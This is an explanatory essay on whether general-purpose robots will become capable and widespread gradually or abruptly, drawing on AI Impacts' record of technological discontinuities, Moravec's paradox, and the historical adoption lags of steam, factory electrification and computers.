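# Will Robots Become Capable Gradually or Abruptly? The Historical Record and the Warning Signs

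## What would it mean for robots to arrive gradually or abruptly?

A robot is a machine that senses the physical world and acts on it. Robots have worked in factories since the 1960s, where they weld car bodies, spray paint and assemble electronics. About five million work there now, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), an annual count by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. People still do most of the physical work outside factories, such as nursing, cleaning, repairing, building and cooking. Companies and laboratories are trying to build robots for that work too, and forecasters disagree about how quickly they would spread. They might spread over decades, as most machines have. Or they might be of little use until their software can handle unfamiliar objects and places, and then take on most physical jobs within a few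 years.

### Robots, policies and generalization

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defines a robot as any engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects. This includes self-driving cars, drones and surgical instruments that a surgeon steers by remote control. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study of American jobs by the AI company Anthropic, covers only machines that act autonomously, which excludes the surgical instruments. The narrower meaning suits a question about human labour, because a remote-controlled machine still takes up its operator's time.

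In robotics, a policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into movements. Today it is usually a trained neural network. Manipulation means handling objects with arms, hands or grippers, as distinct from walking or driving.

Every minute or so in a car plant, a car body stops in front of a welding arm bolted to the floor, and the arm follows a path an engineer wrote in advance to weld the same seam. The arm hardly needs to sense anything, because each car body stops in the same position. If one stopped ten centimetres too far along, the arm would follow the same path and miss the seam.

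Household tasks are different. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoid robots make beds and bring residents water for their pills. No engineer could write the robots' paths in advance, because the sheets lie in a new heap each morning, the cup may have moved, and there may be someone in the bed. The policy has to produce suitable movements from what the cameras show.

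Long before learning machines worked well, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how they would differ from programmed ones. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) imagined a robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef in a customer's kitchen. Under a fixed program, it will bang its elbow every time until the manufacturer ships a correction. A learning robot has alternatives, such as chopping with the other hand, and a numerical weight on each. Every collision lowers the weight of the movement that led to it, so after enough collisions the robot changes hands.

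Robots now learn mostly from examples. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) to make a bed many times, and engineers then train a neural network to produce similar movements from similar camera images. Some of these networks, called vision-language-action models, also take written or spoken instructions. But examples are scarce. Stanford University reports that the largest robot datasets hold at most about a million recorded episodes, while developers train language models on trillions of word fragments.

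Because of that scarcity, much depends on generalization, which means succeeding in places, with objects or at tasks that were absent from the training data. If a policy trained on a hundred beds in one building can make a bed in another building, it has generalized to a new place. Making a bed with a duvet would test it on a new object, and folding towels would be a new task. Researchers call an attempt zero-shot when the training data contained nothing from the place, object or task being tested, and the term means little unless they also say which of those was new.

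A general-purpose robot is one that people can give many different physical tasks without rebuilding or reprogramming it for each. Moravec called it a universal robot and thought mass production might become possible in about a decade, but no such robot appeared in that time.

### Capability, adoption and effect

"Arrival" can refer to three quantities that may change at different rates. Capability is what the best robot can do, adoption is how many robots do paid work, and effect is what happens to human physical work and its wages.

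At present the three are far apart. On capability, Anthropic estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. Robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings, such as an assembly line laid out around the machine. Capability has also grown slowly, with robots each year becoming able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. If that rate held, the work still beyond them would halve roughly every 34 years.

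Adoption lags far behind, mainly because of cost. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3% of job tasks. That share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices kept falling at their past rate, which was about 3% a year according to *Robots can do 74% of physical work* (Choi, 2026), a Korean news report on the study in iNews24. The forecast depends on that rate continuing, an assumption that people who expect an abrupt change mostly reject. Meanwhile, the number of factory robots grew by 9% in 2025 and has a little more than doubled in seven years.

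Effect is the hardest of the three to judge. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in jobs where robots could do more of the work. This comparison between jobs does not show how robots affected wages overall, which also depend on comparative advantage, meaning the work in which people give up the least other output. A job also consists of many tasks, and a robot may master the central one without replacing anybody. In Choi's welding example, a robot with cameras and AI can make the weld, but automating the work around it, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a human worker.

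### How a smooth curve can produce a sudden one

A robot can improve gradually while the cheaper choice switches abruptly from a worker to the robot. In an invented example, a warehouse worker packs 100 boxes an hour for $25, or 25 cents a box. A robot packs at the same speed for 5 cents a box, but every box it gets wrong costs $4 because somebody has to find it, repack it and perhaps replace the contents. At a 90% success rate, errors add 40 cents a box, so the robot costs 45 cents. At 94% it costs 29 cents, at 95% it costs the same as the worker, and at 96% it costs 21 cents.

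Suppose the success rate climbs steadily from 90% by one percentage point a year. For five years no warehouse has a reason to buy the robot, and in the sixth year they all do, although the robot improved no faster that year than before. The break-even point of 95% is the reliability threshold for this job, the success rate above which the robot is worth using.

Adoption looks sudden partly because the example assumes that all warehouses are alike. If a mistake costs $2 at a warehouse that ships paperbacks and $8 at one that ships glassware, their thresholds are 90% and 97.5%, and the orders spread out over more than seven years. Real customers differ in wages, floor plans and tolerance for breakage, so the same steady improvement can lead to abrupt adoption in one industry and gradual adoption in another.

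Capability can also jump while adoption stays gradual. Suppose a new policy lifts the success rate from 80% to 99% within a month. Every warehouse wants the robot at once, and there are 500,000 packing stations to fill. If manufacturers deliver 5,000 robots in the first year, and the number at work then doubles annually, filling the stations takes between six and seven more years. If the number doubled only as fast as the number of factory robots has, it would take about 45 years.

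### Discontinuities and fast growth

The jump from 80% to 99% is an example of a discontinuity. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI progress, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure substantially above what its past trend would predict. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. The paper's example is computer chess, where performance in 2007 jumped by a bit more than five years' worth of progress. If the packing robot had been gaining one percentage point a year before its jump, the discontinuity would be 19 years.

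Fast growth is different from abrupt change. If the number of robots starts at 1,000 and doubles every year, there will be about a million after ten years, half of them added in the tenth year. The change will feel abrupt to a packer who first meets a robot that year. But the growth rate never changed, and anyone who had plotted the first five years could have predicted the rest.

A feedback loop, in which AI helps to improve AI or robots help to build robots, is a kind of fast growth. Each step would be only a little quicker than the one before, so AI Impacts does not strictly count such a loop as a discontinuity, though it grants that a fast enough one would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it. The group also excludes first appearances, because the number of robots of any new model goes from zero to one on its first day, which is infinitely many years of progress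 by this measure but uninformative. For robots, the distinction between fast growth and discontinuity matters in practice because fast growth leaves a record that people can watch, while a true discontinuity may not.

### Are robots a general-purpose technology?

Economists call the few inventions that reshape whole economies general-purpose technologies. *General-Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) gives the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples, and lists three properties they share. They are pervasive, meaning that most of the economy uses them, and they have an inherent potential for technical improvement. They also have innovational complementarities, meaning that a better version of the technology makes it more worthwhile for the industries that use it to invent things of their own, as cheap electric motors did for the makers of power tools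 and refrigerators.

Robots today pass the improvement test, though slowly, as the 2% a year suggests, but they are not yet pervasive. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) imply that electronics, car making, and metal and machinery took about 72% of them. These figures exaggerate the concentration a little, because industrial robots are factory machines by definition. Sales of professional service robots, which work in places such as hospitals and warehouses, rose by 24% in the latest count, the International Federation of Robotics' *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent* (2026). Even so, robots are cheaper than people at only 0.3% of job tasks, so they are a long way from being used everywhere.

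The evidence on complementarity is mixed. According to the International Federation of Robotics, advances in AI, machine vision and sensing are widening the range of jobs that robots can do at a profit, but these are cases of other inventions improving robots. It is harder to find whole industries inventing new products and methods because of robots, except in manufacturing and logistics. A working general-purpose robot could change both kinds of evidence, which is much of the reason people care whether one is close.

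### Moravec's paradox

For decades the standard reason to expect robots to arrive late was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Moravec wrote that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". In the early 1970s, programs that reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. By 1991 a desk-sized computer could play chess among the world's top hundred players if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

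Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made large parts of the brain very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not especially good at it. They seemed good only because they had no competition. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds a reason why people find this surprising. They judge a skill to be hard when the best performers are far ahead of the average, as in mathematics. Walking and grasping look easy because evolution has brought nearly everybody close to the same high level.

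If that is right, office work will be automated first and manual work last. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, expected that computers might soon do most information work while people still did construction, repair, cleaning and transport. Erdil likewise expected the work of software engineers to be automated before that of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, though he called this speculative.

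Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to problems that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those out almost guarantees that the paradox will appear to hold. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill machines could not master until deep learning produced a leap in object recognition around 2012. Robots did lag behind reasoning programs for half a century, but Narayanan's criticism weakens any inference from that lag to another long wait.

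### The main positions

Narayanan holds that a robotics breakthrough could come at any time but that even breakthrough technologies take years to deploy, which gives society time to adapt. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, doubts that such a breakthrough is near, since the public has seen many demonstration videos but no robot equivalent of ChatGPT. AI Impacts, writing about AI in general, thinks large discontinuities are so rare in any technology that nobody should expect one without a strong specific reason. Moravec predicted a more capable generation of robots each decade, with machines able to replace people in every essential task some time after 2050. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, takes the displacement of working horses within fifteen years as its precedent and expects machines to do virtually anything a human can by the 2040s. Newman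 reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles expect humanoid robots to build more of themselves and set off an economic "explosion".

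## How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts collected historical cases over about five years to find out how rare large discontinuities are. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes the results for 37 technological trends. Ten events each put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend, and five more put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 events looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier record was too short, sparse or noisy to be sure.

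### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends (AI Impacts, 2019). For each technology they investigated, they looked for measures with usable historical figures. One measure for cotton gins, which take the seeds out of raw cotton, was the weight of cotton a person could gin in a day.

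They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Catching up to the old trend therefore counts as zero, even if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground in a day.

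Whether a technology jumped far ahead of its trend depends heavily on what researchers take that trend to be. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, it came about 400 years early. But British warships, the best available record of ship size, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

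A researcher also judged whether each jump lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and the group calls the ones that did "robust". The *Great Eastern* kept its place among the ten robust jumps of more than a century:

| Year | Event | Measure that jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
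| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
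| 1931 | George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor, YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

### Which measures jump

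Several of these jumps were less useful than the years of progress they represented would suggest. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words and failed after about a month. A message of more than 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than chemical explosives of the same weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they delivered more explosive power per dollar.

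Across the whole collection, too, product features jumped more often than measures of how well a product does its main job. Features are qualities that are welcome but are not the point of the product, such as the size of a ship. Cotton ginned per person per day, by contrast, is a measure of performance. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the doubtful ones, while the six measures of product performance averaged 0.3. Six is a small number, but some famous inventions fit the same pattern. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor. AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 leap in object recognition, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was just two years old. On this evidence, a robot's top running speed is more likely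 to jump than the cost of packing a box.

Of the 38 trends in the final tally, 12 (32%) contained at least one robust jump more than a century ahead of trend. Averaged over the years the records cover, that is about one such jump per trend every thousand years, a rate of 0.1% a year.

These figures are too high for technology in general, because the researchers investigated trends that somebody already suspected of jumping. AI Impacts therefore treats them as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they did not follow every trend through its whole history, but this error is smaller. Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the robust events.

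### A less selective sample

In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by rating technologies that nobody had picked for being abrupt. Sempere took fifty from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which includes aviation, ceramics, condoms and roller coasters. After reading mostly the Wikipedia article on each, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the certain or possible jumps were "big", including aviation, radar, aluminium and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

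Sempere found big jumps in twelve of the fifty technologies, or 24%. Sempere assumed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in fifty, or roughly 10%. To estimate timing, Sempere excluded printing, whose jump came in the fifteenth century. For each of the other eleven, Sempere counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's start if later, to its first big jump. The average was 88 years, which is roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that jumps at all. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

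AI Impacts also estimated 0.1% a year, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sempere's figure depends on a guess that a third of the cases would survive, and the AI Impacts figure averages over trends that include thousands of years of ancient building. Sempere also acknowledged that people interested in discontinuities tend to see too many of them. Some of the twelve cases are not jumps in capability. Petroleum, for example, is included because its adoption took off around 1850, after thousands of years of minor uses.

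Sempere rated robotics a "maybe" and marked the size of any jump "small". Robotics had progressed more since the eighteenth century than in all earlier history, Sempere noted, but robots were not yet "pretty good" in an absolute sense. Automation, rated separately, was also a "maybe", with a medium-sized jump. The candidates were the industrial controllers of the early 1900s, the switch to digital control in the 1960s, and the Kiva robots that move shelves in Amazon's warehouses. So as of 2020, robotics had shown no clear jump. This is weak evidence about the future, because the change people now argue about, from machines that need a prepared setting to machines that do not, had not yet happened.

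### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten largest jumps are records for crossing the Atlantic: the two cables, the flight and the missile. A crossing requires a minimum range, so a vehicle that covers 1,500 miles at high speed doesn't count toward the record if the far shore is 1,600 miles away.

By 1919, Atlantic passenger ships had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, as shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner. That June, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that ships would have needed another 351 years to reach that speed at their previous rate of improvement.

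Aeroplanes had not made any such leap. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which liners averaged on their record crossings by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Their speed and range both increased over the next 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. When their range reached 1,600 miles, all those gains in speed entered the record on one day. The general airspeed record contains only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956.

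Adoption then took decades. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* traces mass air travel across the ocean to a 1945 flight with 12 passengers, before which flying boats had carried a few rich and important people. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* reports that about 312,000 passengers a year were crossing by air by 1950, and that companies began to give up their liner services in that decade. Ships lost their passengers more than thirty years after the record flight.

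The missile is a purer case because its range and speed are nearly the same thing. In 1945 the fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across the Atlantic flew at 288 knots. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which travelled at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the jump was equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The shortest time for a weapon to get from Moscow to New York fell from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

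A ballistic missile had to be fast to cross the ocean at all. An aircraft can fly for as long as its fuel lasts, but a ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so its range depends on the speed it reaches at the start. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at speed v can travel at most v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Travelling 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres, therefore requires a launch speed of about 5,000 metres per second. At 45 degrees, the launch angle that gives the greatest range, the horizontal part of that speed is about 7,000 knots. A missile with a horizontal speed below 2,314 knots, slow enough to keep the jump under a century of progress at the earlier rate, would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres.

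Grace points out that somebody could therefore have forecast the jump. Rocket speeds started lower than aeroplane speeds but were rising faster. Anyone who plotted both and had worked out the 7,000-knot minimum could have seen that rockets would reach it while aircraft were still flying at hundreds of knots. The date would have been uncertain, but physics nearly fixed the size of the jump in advance. Nobody could have seen the jump coming from past speed records alone, so the forecaster had to track rockets before they reached the minimum. A robot's reliability threshold, such as the 95% success rate in the packing example, is a minimum of the same kind.

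Other jumps would have escaped this method. For about a thousand years, explosives had been between half and twice as powerful as TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They drew on the recent discovery of nuclear fission, and by the time anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous project to build one. Superconductors are similar. Physicists thought a 1957 theory implied that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 a ceramic reached roughly that limit, and the next year a related one passed 90 kelvin. The Paris Gun may have needed no technical advance. Grace suggests that one had been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building until the German army wanted to frighten the people of Paris.

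### Sudden for whom?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology and statistics, objected to this approach in the comments on Sempere's estimate. Branwen argued that with enough archives, hindsight and choice of variables, a researcher can make almost anything look continuous. The Industrial Revolution follows a smooth curve on some measure, and so do case counts from the coronavirus pandemic. A few specialists may watch a number climb for weeks or years, often without knowing what it will lead to, but this is little help to everyone else. Branwen proposed asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and for the way they make decisions. European ships improved gradually over centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

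Sempere replied that the estimate had not worked that way. Radar went through a series of versions in the Second World War, each slightly better than the last, but Sempere still counted it as a discontinuity because government funding made progress so fast. Radar also met Branwen's test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had radar. If the method did lean towards smoothness, 24% would be a lower bound on the share of technologies with big jumps.

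That answers the charge of bias, but not Branwen's larger point about who has time to respond. Whether an event is a discontinuity doesn't settle how much time people have. Shipping lines had decades to react to the flight of 1919, although it was 351 years ahead of trend. The first months of the pandemic were not a discontinuity, since the number of cases was growing at a fairly steady rate, yet most governments could not keep up. A care home, or a city deciding how many nurses to train, needs to know whether robots will arrive faster than it can change its plans, and a count of discontinuities does not measure that.

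### What the base rate implies for robots

If robot capability behaves like the trends that AI Impacts collected, the chance of a robust jump of more than a century is about 0.1% a year, or 1% over a decade, and that is probably too high. If robotics belongs to the minority of technologies that jump, Sempere's 1% a year gives about 10% over a decade. For AI specifically, Sempere raised the estimated chance of ever seeing a large jump from 10% to about 30%, and said this was a judgement rather than a calculation. All these figures cover a jump at any time in a technology's life, not at a particular moment such as when robot policies begin to generalize.

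Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do 2% of the work that was still beyond them. At that rate, a hundred years of progress would open up 87% of the remaining work, so a single advance would have to open up that much to count as a hundred-year jump. A ten-year jump would open up 18%. Jumps of ten years or more, including the doubtful ones, occurred in 20 of the 38 trends. The record therefore gives good reason to doubt that one new robot policy will take over nearly all physical work, but much weaker reason to doubt a smaller jump that still matters a great deal to the people in a few occupations.

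Progress may also be smoother when more people are working on a problem. AI Impacts noticed that the transatlantic speed record rose in small steps while shipping lines were competing for it, and in larger steps in the age of aircraft, when fewer people were trying to break it. The group considers this weak evidence that jumps are more likely when fewer people are trying. Many companies are now trying to build general-purpose robots, so if this idea is right, a sudden leap by one of them is a little less likely.

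But progress can also speed up for good, and this has been common. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a warning that faster progress may follow. Sometimes progress speeds up without much of a jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles an hour each year afterwards, yet measured against the whole history of the record, no car was even ten years ahead of the trend. If the work still beyond robots began to shrink by 20% a year instead of 2%, it would halve in about three years instead of 34, and a search for discontinuities might find nothing.

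The choice of measure could also hide a change. Anthropic's estimate already includes tasks that robots can do only in a setting arranged around them. A control policy that let them do the same tasks in any ordinary kitchen or hospital ward would barely raise the estimate, but it might determine whether anyone outside a factory buys a robot. Similarly, the Atlantic speed record in 1910 did not reflect the yearly improvement in aeroplanes.

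## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to spread?

Steam engines, factory motors and computers took decades to go from usable to widely used, a delay called adoption lag. One large reason was that owners had to rebuild their workplaces. Designers of human-shaped robots hope to avoid this by building machines that can use the same doors, stairs and tools as people.

### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that in 1800 steam engines supplied Britain with 35,000 horsepower, while water supplied 120,000. Steam did not catch up with water until 1830, when each supplied 160,000. By 1870 steam supplied about two million horsepower, or 90% of the total, but mines and cotton mills still used almost half of that steam power and farms used hardly any.

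For a long time steam was too expensive for most uses. A horsepower cost a Lancashire cotton mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned 12.5 pounds of coal for work that later high-pressure engines did with five. Tin miners in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Cotton mills had to wait for a better boiler, which arrived in the early 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower then fell to about £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870.

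Steam's effect on the economy came later still. Crafts estimates that steam engines and railways together added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870. By these estimates, the strongest period began about 80 years after Watt's patent. The published version of the paper (2004) puts the peak at about 100 years after it.

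Much of this time was spent improving the engine, so it overstates the adoption lag. Steam railways spread much faster. The first major line opened in 1830, Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's national output. Heavy equipment can spread within about twenty years when investors are convinced it will be profitable. For robots, the decades since the 1960s may be like the years between Watt's engine and a good boiler, when engineers were still improving the technology.

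### The factory motor, step by step

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts all turned from morning to night even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity changed this arrangement.

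At first owners took out the steam engine, put in a large electric motor and left the shafts in place. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some factory owners adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 different shops. A manager could switch off the motors in a shop that had no work. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

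The next step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. A motor shared by a group only has to meet the average load, because the machines rarely all work hard at once, while a motor for one machine has to meet that machine's peak. Unit drive therefore needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

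Replacing shafts and belts with electric motors was profitable because owners could then rearrange the factory, placing machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been, and more light reached the floor. Operators could keep a machine at a steady speed or change its speed without shifting a belt. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have switched even if the motors had used several times as much power as the shafts.

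Motors spread through American factories long before productivity surged, as Devine's figures show:

| Year | Share of machine-driving power from electric motors | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the twenty years to 1919, motors went from almost nothing to over half of factory power, and output per hour rose by 28%, followed by a 72% rise in the next ten years. Devine attributes the faster growth to unit drive, which became the usual method only after the First World War. Nobody collected statistics on which kind of drive factories used, so Devine infers the date from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes.

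David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find that growth in output relative to labour and capital combined sped up in 13 of 14 manufacturing industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. They argue that electricity was only part of that cause. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had new reasons to save labour, hire more carefully and keep the workers they had.

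### Why factories waited

David and Wright attribute the slow start of factory electrification mostly to old factories that still worked. A mill with a sound steam engine and shafts gained too little from electric motors to justify scrapping its old equipment. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, therefore spread mainly through new factories, and firms built many of those in the 1920s.

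Suppliers were slow too. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, and cheap power from large utilities became common only over the following decade. Toolmakers still designed their machines to be driven by belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted just 30% of their models to take individual motors.

Countries that started electrifying later did it faster. By 1930 Japan's factories had moved further towards electric power than American ones, using borrowed technology. Many small Japanese workshops were mechanizing for the first time, so they had no steam plant to scrap and could begin with small motors. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories had roughly caught up with American ones.

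### Computers

*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares the spread of electricity and information technology in the United States. It dates the electricity era from 1894, when electricity reached 1% of the typical industry's power, and the computer era from 1971, when computers reached 1% of its capital. Electricity levelled off after 35 years, in 1929, when nearly 70% of homes had it. Computers entered homes at about the same pace but spread through industry more slowly, and their share of business capital was still rising when the data ended in the early 2000s.

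Computers spread more slowly than electricity even though their price fell much faster. Relative to other goods, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, or a little over 2% cheaper each year. Computing power became 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960, or about 20% cheaper each year. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the rapid fall in prices may have delayed adoption, since buyers who waited a year could get a much better machine. Households also had to learn to use computers, whereas electric lights required no training.

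Computers were also slow to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, replies that such a delay is normal for a general-purpose technology. Firms need new buildings, skills, forms of organization, laws and habits to use it well, and David expects these to take decades. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about David's 1990 comparison of computers with electricity, adds that productivity may appear to fall at first, because firms pay for learning and equipment before they produce more.

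Crafts thinks it was surprising that people expected so much from computers so soon. Computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain, and about 1.8 points a year between 1996 and 2001. The method used to adjust computer prices for quality somewhat exaggerates the gap between computers and steam. Counting from the first microprocessor in 1971, the surge took about 25 years to arrive, compared with about 40 for electricity and 80 for steam. Three cases are too few to extrapolate from, but they do not suggest that every such technology must take half a century.

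### Lags across countries and technologies

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that a technology arrived in a country 45 years after its invention on average. This "adoption lag" includes years when the invention barely worked, but not the years it took to spread within a country after arriving.

Records seldom show when the first telephone or lorry reached a country, so the researchers infer the date from the shape of the later growth in use. In a simplified version of their equation:

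log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − year of invention − lag)

The last term climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If c is 1, it adds about 20% a year to use five years after arrival, but only 2% a year after fifty. If use in a country is low but still climbing steeply, the country probably started late, whereas if use is low and the curve has flattened, it probably started early and makes little use of the technology, which gives a low value of a. In the 2008 draft of the same paper, the method gave imprecise or implausible estimates, such as adoption long before invention, for about a third of the combinations of country and technology.

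The draft also reports wide variation, with a standard deviation of 39 years around its average of 47. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between countries 18%, so the technology matters more than the country.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies, with data up to 2023, and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

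| Technology | Year to which the paper dates its invention | Average lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

On average, a technology invented ten years later than another has an adoption lag about 10% shorter. Comin and Hobijn found this speed-up throughout the two centuries, so it began long before digital technology.

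The most recent figures are less convincing. Data that end in 2023 cannot show a forty-year lag for a technology invented in 2009, so the slowest adopters are missing. All three technologies invented after 1990 are generations of mobile network, and their data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Both studies also cover only technologies that became important, not the many that never spread.

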